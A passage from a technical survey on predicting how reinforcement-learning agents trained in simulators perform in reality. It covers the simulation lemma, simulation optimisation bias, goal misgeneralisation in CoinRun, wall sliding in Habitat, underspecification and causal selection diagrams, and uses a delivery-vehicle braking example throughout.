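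In *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021) argue more generally that training methods that add artificial disturbances to a simulator assume its errors come from wrongly set parameters. They doubt that such training will be enough without extensive real-world testing when the real system is more complex than the simulator's equations allow, which is often the case.

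Their alternative is to learn the mismatch from data, without having to identify which simplification caused it. Using a small number of recordings from the real system, they estimate how much more or less likely each next state is in reality than in the simulator, then reweight the simulated results to match. The method can need a lot of data because their bound on the error of these estimates shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many. The simulator must also give some probability to everything that can happen in reality. If its brakes act instantly, for example, a simulated vehicle never keeps its full speed just after a firm braking command, so reweighting can't account for a real vehicle that does.

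Varying parameters has the same limit in climate science. The National Research Council describes a study that ran one climate model 2,578 times with different starting conditions and different values for six parameters governing clouds and rain. To learn about errors in the equations themselves, the council suggests comparing different climate models, but it warns that these probably share many of the same approximations. Likewise, training a policy in three braking simulators doesn't prepare it for the delay if all three simulators omit that delay.

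### Placing the discrepancy inside the model

A correction to stopping distances does not fix the model's other predictions. The developers may also want to know, without running the experiment, how fast the vehicle will be moving if it hits the gate. The Kennedy–O'Hagan equation would need a separate discrepancy for this impact speed, and the developers have no measurements from which to estimate it.

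Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, propose moving the discrepancy to the place where the error arises. They start from the observation that many models in physics and engineering combine a highly reliable theory with less reliable "embedded" models that fill its gaps. In the braking simulator, the reliable theory is Newton's account of how forces change motion. The embedded model is the assumption that full braking force follows the command at once. Oliver and colleagues would attach the uncertainty to that assumption and leave Newton alone. In outline, the change is from

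output = model(assumption) + discrepancy

to

output = model(assumption + discrepancy).

The correction then affects everything the simulator calculates. Developers can estimate the delay from measured stopping distances and use it to predict impact speeds that nobody has measured. For example, in the fitted simulator without delay, a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second can stop in time if it brakes 2.75 metres from the gate. If the simulator includes the 0.2-second delay, the same vehicle covers the first metre at full speed, brakes over the remaining 1.75 metres, and hits the gate at about 2.7 metres per second.

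Such a prediction needs more than a good fit to the measurements. Oliver and colleagues set out several requirements:

- The underlying theory must be beyond doubt in the new situation.
- Each embedded model must stay within the conditions where someone has calibrated and tested it. The whole system may still be new. A building can have an untried shape as long as the strain at each point in its beams stays within the range for which engineers have tested the material.
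- The measurements must be sensitive to the same parts of the model as the prediction. Tests from 20 metres per second are a poor guide to the delay, which accounts for only a tenth or so of the distance.
- The analyst needs a specific hypothesis about what causes the error.

Oliver and colleagues illustrate the last point with a simulated weight on a spring, slowed by a damper. The available data are positions over time for weights of mass 1 and 2, and the task is to predict the top speed of a weight of mass 5. The model treats the damping as constant, but in the simulation that stands in for reality, the fluid in the damper warms up as it works, which changes the damping. They compare three hypothetical analysts who know different amounts about this.

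An analyst who believes the model is correct gets precise parameter values and model output that is close to the measurements in absolute terms. But given the model's stated uncertainty, some of the measurements are nearly impossible. Their scores are about one in a million, and any score below 0.05 or 0.01 would cast doubt on the model. Oliver and colleagues reject the model for prediction because the analyst can't explain the errors and so can't tell how they will grow.

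Oliver and colleagues hold that an analyst who knows the damping model is faulty, but not why, cannot make a confident prediction for the heavier weight, however well a statistical correction fits the data.

An analyst who has also noticed the damper getting warm can use this to make a prediction for a heavier weight. A heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so the fluid's temperature should vary less, and so should the damping. The range of damping values that fits the lighter weight should therefore be wide enough for the heavier one. The spread of values needed to fit the data fell from 0.041 for mass 1 to 0.023 for mass 2, which supports this reasoning. The resulting prediction for mass 5 included the true value.

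The last two analysts use the same equations and the same representation of the error, and differ only in whether they know its cause. In a list of simplifications, "damping is constant" is therefore much less useful than "damping is constant, but the real fluid changes as it warms", because the added detail lets a reader work out when the error will be large.

Oliver and colleagues' example is a toy problem with a known answer, and they acknowledge that an unrecognised phenomenon could invalidate a prediction even after every check had passed.

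Their approach also depends on a reliable theory, which developers of software sandboxes rarely have. A developer who knows that the training tools never time out can add time-outs to the sandbox, but has no equivalent of Newton's laws for predicting how often time-outs will happen in deployment or what customers will do while they wait. The developer has to learn both from records of real use, and both may change when the service or its customers do.

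## From an error in the environment to a failure of the agent

Even developers who know how far their simulator is from reality must still estimate how much worse the agent will perform, as the fourth premise requires. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, puts an upper limit on this loss in performance, but the limit is often too loose to use. The actual loss depends on which situations the policy gets into, and training affects this by favouring policies that benefit from the simulator's errors.

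### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), while studying how an agent can explore an unknown environment efficiently. Modern versions, such as the one in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), treat errors in rewards separately from errors in transitions.

Assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Let e_R be the largest error in the simulator's reward for any state and action. Let e_T be the largest error in its transitions, measured by *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probability of any set of next states in the simulator and its probability in reality. If the delivery vehicle's wheels slip on 1% of real braking commands and never slip in the simulator, e_T is 0.01.

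The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that a policy can expect from there. It equals the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. This is true in the simulator and in reality, so one can compare the two a step at a time. Let D be the largest difference between any state's real and simulated values. It has three sources:

- The simulated reward may be wrong by up to e_R.
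- The simulator may put up to e_T of the probability on the wrong next states. All values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so this changes the average by at most e_T/(1−γ), which discounting reduces to γe_T/(1−γ).
- The simulator may give the next state the wrong value. That error is at most D, or γD after discounting.

Adding these gives

D ≤ e_R + γe_T/(1−γ) + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma:

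D ≤ e_R/(1−γ) + γe_T/(1−γ)².

D is also an upper limit on the size of the sim-to-real gap G(π), when the score is the total discounted reward.

A 1% transition error can have a minor or enormous effect, depending on how far ahead the agent looks. Kearns and Singh show that rewards more than a small multiple of 1/(1−γ) steps away add little to the total. If the braking software makes ten decisions a second, it looks about one second ahead at γ = 0.9 and about ten seconds ahead at γ = 0.99. With perfect rewards and e_T = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is 99 out of a possible 100, which rules out almost nothing. The horizon enters the formula twice because a longer horizon gives the vehicle more chances to slip and more future reward to lose with each slip.

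Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that part of this looseness comes from the derivation. It adds a new 1% error at every step, and over a long horizon these add up to more than 100% of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the simulated and real futures still overlap. After t steps, they share at least (1−e_T)^t of their probability. With perfect rewards, the exact worst case is then

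1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−e_T)).

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Simulation lemma, e_T = 0.01 | 0.9 | 99 |
| Lobel and Parr's exact worst case | 0.83 | 49.7 |

Their worst-case example amounts to a permanent breakdown. In the simulator, the vehicle earns 1 at every step forever. In reality, it has a 1% chance at each step of breaking down for good and earning nothing from then on. Over the longer horizon, this risk cuts the total value by about half.

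These bounds compare one policy in two environments. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the simulator falls short of the best policy for the real vehicle by at most twice the bound.

### Why actual losses are often smaller

Few errors are as bad as a permanent breakdown. If the vehicle loses half a point with each slip before it recovers, a 1% slip rate leads to a total loss of about half a point at γ = 0.99, compared with the lemma's limit of 99.

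*CSE 542*, Jamieson's university lecture slides on reinforcement learning theory, gives the lemma as an exact equation that explains this. At each step, an error contributes γ times the difference between the average value of the real next states and that of the simulated ones, so an error that replaces one state with another of equal value contributes nothing. The simulator can get the pattern of fallen leaves on the road completely wrong without affecting the vehicle's score, provided the leaves don't affect grip or the cameras. Errors that raise the simulated value can also cancel errors that lower it.

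The lemma also assumes the largest error at every step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proves a version that weights each error by how often the policy encounters it in reality. If the 1% error affects only 5% of the vehicle's steps, the limit at γ = 0.99 falls from 99 to about 5. To use this version, developers need to know which states the policy will encounter after deployment, and they may not know this in advance.

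*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that the loss of a policy trained in many randomised simulators can grow more slowly than the length of the task, provided the set of simulators is finite or satisfies a smoothness condition. The simulation lemma's upper limit on the loss grows with the square of the task's length.

Total variation works badly for the missing brake delay. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 8 metres per second when the policy brakes. A tenth of a second later, the simulated speed is 7.5 and the real speed is still 8. The two distributions don't overlap, so e_T is 1, the same as if the simulator had stopped the vehicle instantly. At γ = 0.9, the lemma then gives a bound of 90 on the loss, although the largest possible loss is 10.

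Dann and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance* for continuous quantities such as speed. It measures how far apart the predictions are, which here is half a metre per second. Their limit multiplies this distance by the steepest rate at which value changes from one state to another. For the vehicle, that rate is very high near the gate, where a few centimetres separate a delivery from a collision, so the limit is loose where the developers most need a tight one.

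A low limit can show that a listed simplification is harmless. A high one doesn't show that the agent will fail.

### Why training favours the simulator's errors

The lemma's limit holds for every policy. But some of the reasons to expect a smaller loss, such as rare visits to the faulty states and errors that cancel, apply only if the policy is unrelated to the errors. Training undermines this condition because it compares many policies and keeps those with the highest simulated scores.

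Suppose two braking policies would each score 10 in reality. The simulator's estimate for each is too high by 1 or too low by 1, with equal probability and independently. Neither estimate is biased. The developers keep the policy with the higher estimate. Three times in four, at least one estimate is 11, so the winner's average estimate is

0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 9 = 10.5.

With ten such policies, it is almost 11. The winner still scores 10 in reality.

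In that example, the developers are disappointed but haven't chosen a worse policy. They can choose a worse one if the simulator is less accurate for some policies than for others. Suppose a cautious policy scores 10 both in the simulator and in reality. A policy that brakes late scores only 9.5 in reality, but the simulator's estimate is again off by 1 in either direction. Half the time, the estimate for the late-braking policy is 10.5, and the developers choose it. On average, they expect a score of 10.25 and get 9.75.

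Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the *simulation optimisation bias*. They consider a developer who trains on n simulators with randomly drawn parameters. If Ĵₙ(π) is a policy's average score in those n simulators and J(π) is its average over all the simulators the developer could have drawn, then

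bias = E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max J(π) ≥ 0,

where each maximum is over all policies. The bias can't be negative because the policy with the highest J is a candidate in every draw. The winner of a draw scores at least as well in it as that policy does, and that policy's average over many draws is its true J.

The expected bias shrinks or stays the same as n grows. Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity to decide when to stop training. They compare a candidate policy with the best policy they can find for a set of sampled simulators, and stop once an upper estimate of the difference is small enough. Policies trained this way worked on two real balancing devices without further training. But the guarantee assumes that the target system comes from the same distribution as the simulators, so it doesn't cover an omission that all the simulators share, such as the brake delay.

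A shorter paper by the same researchers, *Assessing Transferability in Reinforcement Learning from Randomized Simulations*, shows the effect of changing the simulator itself. The task is to balance a ball on a plate held by a simulated robot arm. The researchers trained neural-network policies in one physics engine and tested them in another, which they had set up to be as similar as possible. The learned policies did worse in the second engine, especially one trained without randomisation. A classical controller derived from equations of motion did well in both. Its settings didn't come from trial runs, so they weren't fitted to the first engine's quirks. But its equations assumed no delay between command and action, and it did worse when the researchers added one.

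Because of this bias, developers have a reason to sort simplifications by the direction of the error as well as its size. Instant brakes make late braking look better than it is, so training will tend to produce late braking. Leaving out air resistance makes simulated stops slightly longer than real ones, which doesn't make late braking look better. An error that makes some behaviour look worse than it is can still do harm, because training may steer the agent away from a policy that would have worked well on the road.

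### Training a simulator against an adversary

Developers who learn a simulator from data usually fit it to be accurate on average. Dann and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal, because a simulator can be 99% accurate and still be wrong about one transition that a policy learns to repeat. They propose choosing the simulator that minimises

max over π of |value of π in reality − value of π in the simulator|.

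This sets up a game in which one player searches for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its true value, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference.

Searching through all policies directly is impractical, so Dann and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An adversarial policy acts in the real environment and earns a reward at each step equal to the simulator's prediction error there. They prove that the best total the adversary can earn, multiplied by a constant, is an upper limit on the discrepancy for any policy. In practice, the procedure repeats four steps:

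1. The adversary acts in the real environment, and the program records what happens.
2. A neural network called the *critic* learns to distinguish real next states from simulated ones.
3. The simulator learns to produce next states that the critic can't distinguish from real ones.
4. The adversary learns to go where the critic finds the largest differences.

A pure adversary might focus on errors that don't matter, such as those in the chaotic motion of a robot that has already fallen over. The practical version therefore also rewards the adversary for doing the task.

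One experiment uses a square room divided by a wall with a narrow gap, where a strong wind pushes the agent off course. A random policy collected too little data from the gap to predict the wind. The critic identified the gap as a region of high error, the next rounds of data collection concentrated on it, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

In five control tasks, Dann and colleagues deliberately included too few examples of difficult dynamics, such as ground contact and joint limits, in the initial data. Their method reduced prediction error in the difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with an ordinary simulator fitted to those data. Average error also fell in four tasks. In the fifth, a pendulum, it rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while error in the difficult region fell by more than half. Developers who chose a pendulum simulator by average error would have rejected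 the one that was more accurate in the difficult region.

A further experiment tested new policies trained only in learned simulators. Each method had a million steps in the target environment to learn its simulator. Policies trained with the adversarial method came close to the best possible score in all four tasks. The comparison method, which collected data with a policy trained only to maximize task rewards, failed in three. Much of the adversarial method's success may come from better data, since Dann and colleagues describe fitting the final simulator to the adversary's data by a standard method.

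The "real" environment in these experiments was a physics simulator, where crashes do no damage. For the delivery vehicle, the adversary could discover the brake delay even if no one had listed it, but only by driving the real vehicle into situations where the simulator predicts badly. The learned simulator, like the policy, would need recent commands as input.

### An audit of a learned simulator

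In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Joyjeet Singh (2026) tested whether a more accurate simulator produces better policies. Singh is an independent researcher, not the Singh who helped introduce the simulation lemma. The paper audits the Robotic World Model, a neural network that replaces the physics simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network predicts the robot's next state from its last 32 states and commands, then feeds its predictions back in to predict further steps. Policies train on predicted sequences of 100 steps, or two seconds of motion. A later version makes five predictions at each step and subtracts their disagreement from the reward, which is meant to keep policies away from situations the network's training data didn't cover.

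Singh rebuilt the network from the published papers and code, and checked that its outputs and training calculations matched the original exactly. This exposed several details that the papers don't mention:

- The training objective has seven terms in the code, four of them active. The paper describes two.
- The paper gives later prediction steps a different weight from earlier ones, but the code does not.
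- The penalty for disagreement uses a standard deviation where the paper has a variance. The first author confirmed that the code is as intended.
- The part that predicts falls trains only on true states, although in use it receives the simulator's own predictions.

Singh also found that the released evaluation code feeds each command to the network one step late, which raised the measured one-step-ahead error by 55%. Someone listing simplifications from the papers alone would have missed all of these.

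The released recording contains 200 seconds of trotting with no falls. To test how this affects policies, Singh built a separate physics model of the robot, in which the original researchers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. Singh then trained policies in three of the rebuilt simulators. Their simulated scores ranged from 3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the released simulator. In the physics model, the policies from the rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, while the policy from the released simulator fell in 10% of episodes.

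The rebuilt simulators almost never predicted falls, which ended at most 0.2% of imagined episodes. The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original researchers' policy. These simulators lacked the penalty for disagreement, but restoring it didn't produce walking. Of two policies trained with it, one stood still and the other always fell.

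"The recording contains no falls" would have been a useful entry in a list of simplifications, since it points to the failure that occurred. To fix this, Singh generated six million new transitions, a quarter of them from earlier policies, many of which were prone to falling, and trained new simulators from scratch, but policies still didn't walk. One learned to end its imagined episodes immediately, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking. Singh attributes part of this result to scaling the new simulators' data incorrectly and training them too briefly.

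In the last experiment, Singh made small changes to the released simulator, which did produce walking policies, by training copies of it further on data from the physics model. Singh tested 18 of these copies, with two or three new policies for each. A walking score measured how well each policy followed speed and turning commands. The original researchers' policy scored 0.942, standing still scored 0.069, and the two policies from the unmodified simulator scored about 0.6. A copy counted as a failure if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

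All 18 copies predicted the physics model's motion better than the unmodified simulator did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Thirteen of them failed, including the three most accurate by each measure. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to stop a copy from producing walking policies.

This doesn't contradict the simulation lemma, which requires a small error in every state. Singh measured error on recordings of a policy that already walked, while a new policy visits other states during training. Accuracy over a few steps also may not last over longer sequences. The policies trained on sequences of 100 steps, and only 2 of the 18 copies were more accurate than the unmodified simulator that far ahead. The five predictions may also have disagreed more in the modified copies, making the penalty for walking too high. Singh has not tested this and does not claim to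 know the cause.

The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and nothing ran on hardware. The recorded data were also simulated, and Singh hand-built the physics model used for testing. All 18 copies derive from the same simulator, and Singh deliberately concentrated the tests near the point where policies stopped walking, so 13 in 18 is not a general failure rate. The policies also had little training, and even those from the unmodified simulator fell in about a third of episodes. The main statistical tests were inconclusive about whether accuracy measures could rank the simulators by how well their policies walked.

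A secondary test ranked the simulators better. Singh ran the original researchers' policy inside each simulator and recorded how well it followed its commands. The resulting order had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the walking scores of newly trained policies, where 1 would be a perfect match. The test may only measure how much each simulator differed from the one it was copied from. It also requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

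## Whether the agent relies on the simplification

Training favours policies that benefit from a simulator's errors, but two policies trained in the same simulator can differ in how much they depend on any one error. The third premise requires developers to know which simplifications a given policy relies on. They can find this out by experiment, and in some cases they can make a good guess before training begins.

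### Measuring reliance

Developers can measure reliance by running the same policy π with and without a simplification s, changing nothing else:

reliance = score of π with s − score of π without s.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's developers add a brake delay to their simulator and test three policies trained without it. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Correct stops, instant brakes | Correct stops, delayed brakes | Reliance |
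|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes late | 99% | 60% | 39 points |
| Brakes early | 97% | 96% | 1 point |
| Barely trained | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

All three policies learned with instant brakes, but only the late-braking one relies heavily on them. The barely trained policy will also do badly on the road, but because it lacks skill, which no list of simplifications would have revealed.

Removing a simplification can make the task harder for any policy, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the policy learned the wrong thing. If the gate comes into view 5 metres ahead of a vehicle moving at 8 metres per second, instant brakes can stop the vehicle in 4.7 metres on a dry road, but with a delay of a third of a second, no policy can stop it in time. Developers can allow for this by comparing the policy with one trained with the delay.

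Removing simplifications one at a time can also miss a problem. Suppose a policy always leaves 4 metres to spare. At 8 metres per second, the delay uses up 2.7 metres and a wet road uses up 3.5 metres, so the vehicle still stops in time with either one alone. With both, it runs 2.2 metres past its stopping point.

### CoinRun: a coin that never moved

CoinRun is a simple video game for testing how well agents play levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. The paper that introduced the game, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), mentions that the coin is always at the far right. This simplification was documented more than two years before *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed what it could lead to.

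Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin in its usual place, then moved it to random reachable positions. The agents still dodged enemies and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. They counted it separately from failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck.

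The score alone can hide this difference. In a *CoinRun* replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. The researchers also saw the agent jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Another agent, trained further with their company's own algorithm and one hint from a human about the goal, collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, so many of the coins the first agent missed were reachable.

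An agent that runs past the coin could be heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time. But the *critic*, the part of the training system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The entry "coin at the far right" is compatible with at least three habits, and two parts of the same system learned different ones.

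When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to cope with coins anywhere. Agents needed more variation in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, which was originally always in the top right corner during training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents improved, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

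In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still lose more than some amount C on the right one. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and suppose that training stops once the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues only the wrong goal will score high enough for training to stop.

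For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing, ignoring the coin lowers the average score by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best score may never correct it. If 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing and C = 0.5, the same policy's average score there falls more than 0.45 below the best. The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The good results with 2% of levels show that training often finds a better one.

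Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a different training method avoids the problem. An adversary keeps choosing the levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score. A policy that comes within ε of the best possible result against this adversary is also within ε of the best score for any mix of levels in deployment. In their experiments, existing versions of the method resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training, though not always. The adversary can choose only levels the simulator can produce, and the rewards there must be correct.

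### Habitat: robots that slid along walls

A simplification in Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots, gave agents a shortcut. A simulated robot that hits a wall at an angle slides along it, as characters do in many video games, where sliding makes control smooth. A real robot usually stops when its bumper touches something.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested how much this matters. They put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned it in three arrangements, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They then ran nine policies on the same routes in the simulator and on a real wheeled robot. Each policy attempted five routes per arrangement, three times each, for a total of 810 simulated and real runs.

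Their main score, SPL, gives credit for reaching the goal and more credit for a shorter path. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if the robot had slid around a corner, so agents could earn credit for paths that cut through walls.

With sliding on, almost all the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, so the simulator was a poor guide to which policies were better. The correlation between simulated and real success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.844 when Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off in the test simulator, without retraining the policies. For SPL, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs of policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five. The new correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the team had searched 22 combinations of sliding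 and motion noise for the best match to these same nine policies.

The published SPL scores also let us calculate how much each policy relies on sliding. The "noise" column gives how much random error the robot's movements had during training, and "estimated depth" means the policy used distances estimated from a colour image.

| Sensor | Noise in training | Sliding in training | Score with sliding | Score without | Reliance | Real robot |
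|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Estimated depth | 0 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Colour | 0 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Depth | 0.5 | No | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Depth | 1 | No | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Estimated depth | 0.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Estimated depth | 1 | No | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Colour | 0.5 | No | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
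| Colour | 1 | No | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Reliance on sliding ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 among the three policies that trained with it. Five of the six that trained without it also scored lower when it was off. These five can't have learned to exploit sliding, but a robot that bumps into things by accident loses less if it slides than if it stops. Average reliance was 0.20 for the policies that trained with sliding and 0.13 for those that trained without it. The difference may not come from sliding, because the three that trained with it also trained without motion noise.

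In this room, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.55 for the other six, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" on real robots. The experiment is much stronger evidence that sliding makes a simulator a poor test of policies than that training with sliding makes policies worse. The two groups were further apart in scans of larger, furnished buildings, with average reliance of 0.27 and 0.17, but no real robot ran there.

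Sliding is still on by default in Habitat, even after the result was published, according to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025). Most researchers now turn it off, but the code for one published method, FGPrompt, left it on for both training and testing. The final setting can be hard to trace because it may depend on several configuration files.

### Underspecification

Policies trained in the same simulator can also differ for reasons that don't appear in any configuration file. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. Which of these models the developers get may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed (the number that determines a program's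 random choices).

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. The standard deviation also depended on the type of distortion, and was only 0.3 points for images with altered brightness.

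They found similar differences in medical software. Ten models for detecting eye disease, all trained on photographs from the same four types of camera, varied more in accuracy on photographs from a fifth type than on the standard test set. The restriction to four types could fairly be listed as a simplification, but it applies equally to all ten models, so it doesn't explain why their accuracy on the fifth type differed.

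D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic model to show how this happens. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D,

where β measures how fast each infected person passes the disease on and D is the number of days for which they are infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Early case numbers can't separate the two. But in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 5%.

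They contrast underspecification with *structural* failures, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. In one example, doctors had drawn on the skin around suspicious lesions before photographing them, and a model learned to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. The ink was evidence of the doctors' judgement, so any model that made the best use of the training data would have used it. A reader who knew about the ink could have predicted this failure, whereas a reader can only list the possibilities when training is underspecified.

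These experiments used models that classify or predict, not agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, but the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time.

An underspecified task can still have predictable results. Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of misgeneralisation in CoinRun with several random seeds. The rewards did not favour going right over going to the coin, but the learning algorithm apparently did, perhaps because going right is easier to learn. A developer who had seen similar agents fail might have guessed this, but the guess would be based on experience with the algorithm as well as the description of the game.

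### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, criticise scientists for listing "threats", the ways a result might fail to transfer to a new setting, without stating the conditions under which it would transfer. A list of simplifications is a list of threats. Pearl and Bareinboim propose the *selection diagram* as an alternative, which records both the threats and the conditions for transfer.

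To draw a selection diagram, the analyst starts with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. The analyst then adds a node S with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. If there is no arrow from S to a variable, the analyst is assuming that its mechanism is the same in both.

For the delivery vehicle, let X be the choice of braking policy, Z the state of the road, and Y whether the vehicle overruns. Suppose that wet roads are more common in deployment than in the simulator, but that a wet road has the same effect in both. The diagram is

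X → Y ← Z ← S.

S affects overruns only through the state of the road. The developers can therefore keep the simulated overrun rates for each kind of road and reweight them:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z).

The sum runs over all road states z. The asterisk marks deployment, and do(x) means that the developers choose the policy instead of observing which one is in use. Suppose a policy overruns on 1% of dry approaches and 20% of wet ones. If 10% of simulated approaches are wet, its overall overrun rate in the simulator is 2.9%. If 40% are wet in deployment, the formula predicts 8.6%. The only deployment data the developers need for this prediction is how often it rains on the route.

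If real tyres also grip a wet road differently from simulated ones, the diagram needs an arrow from S to Y. The simulated rates then no longer carry over to real roads, and the developers have to observe overruns there. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a way to decide whether results carry over for diagrams of any shape.

It may not be possible to tell from the data where S belongs. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to apply in New York, where people have different language skills. The treatment may work differently in New York if the skills differ because New Yorkers are older, but the results carry over unchanged if New Yorkers only learn languages earlier in life. When nobody has recorded age, the same figures fit both explanations, so the analyst has to know something about the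 two cities.

Like Katdare and colleagues' method, the reweighting formula can't account for the missing brake delay, because the simulator never produces a delayed stop. The developers must add the delay to the simulator before they can use the formula, as they would to measure the agent's reliance.

The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests using selection diagrams for self-driving cars. If steering affects a car's path the same way in simulation and reality but the camera images differ, developers could learn the effect of steering mostly in simulation and save their road data for the images. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) similarly represents each change of setting as an intervention on a causal model, and can evaluate a policy under any change that the developers specify. Both approaches depend on someone knowing which mechanisms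 differ, and a developer who assumed that vehicle motion carries over would not have marked the brakes as different.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Selection diagrams represent what the developers know about the causes at work. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result about what the agent itself must know in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They mean that the agent's choices contain the same information as the model, whether or not anything inside the agent looks like a diagram.

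A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Before setting out, an agent chooses between a fast route and a slow one. The fast route earns 1 if the road is dry and −3 if it is wet, and the slow one always earns 0. The fast route is therefore better as long as the chance of a wet road is below 1 in 4. Now suppose that someone wets the road deliberately with probability q and tells the agent the value of q. If the road is naturally wet with probability p, the total chance of a wet road is

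q + (1 − q)p.

An observer raises q and sees the agent switch to the slow route at q = 1/6. If the agent always chooses correctly, the total at that point must be 1/4, so p = 0.1. The observer has learned how often the road is naturally wet just by watching the agent's choices. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover every cause that affects the agent's reward, along with the probabilities.

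If the agent chooses perfectly under every change, the recovered model is exact. If it falls short of the best choice by up to a small amount δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, a sufficiently accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward.
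- The best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are.
- The agent performs well under every change in a very large set, which covers all the environment's variables and random mixtures of changes.
- The agent knows which change has taken place. This makes its task easier, so the conclusion also holds for an agent that copes without being told.

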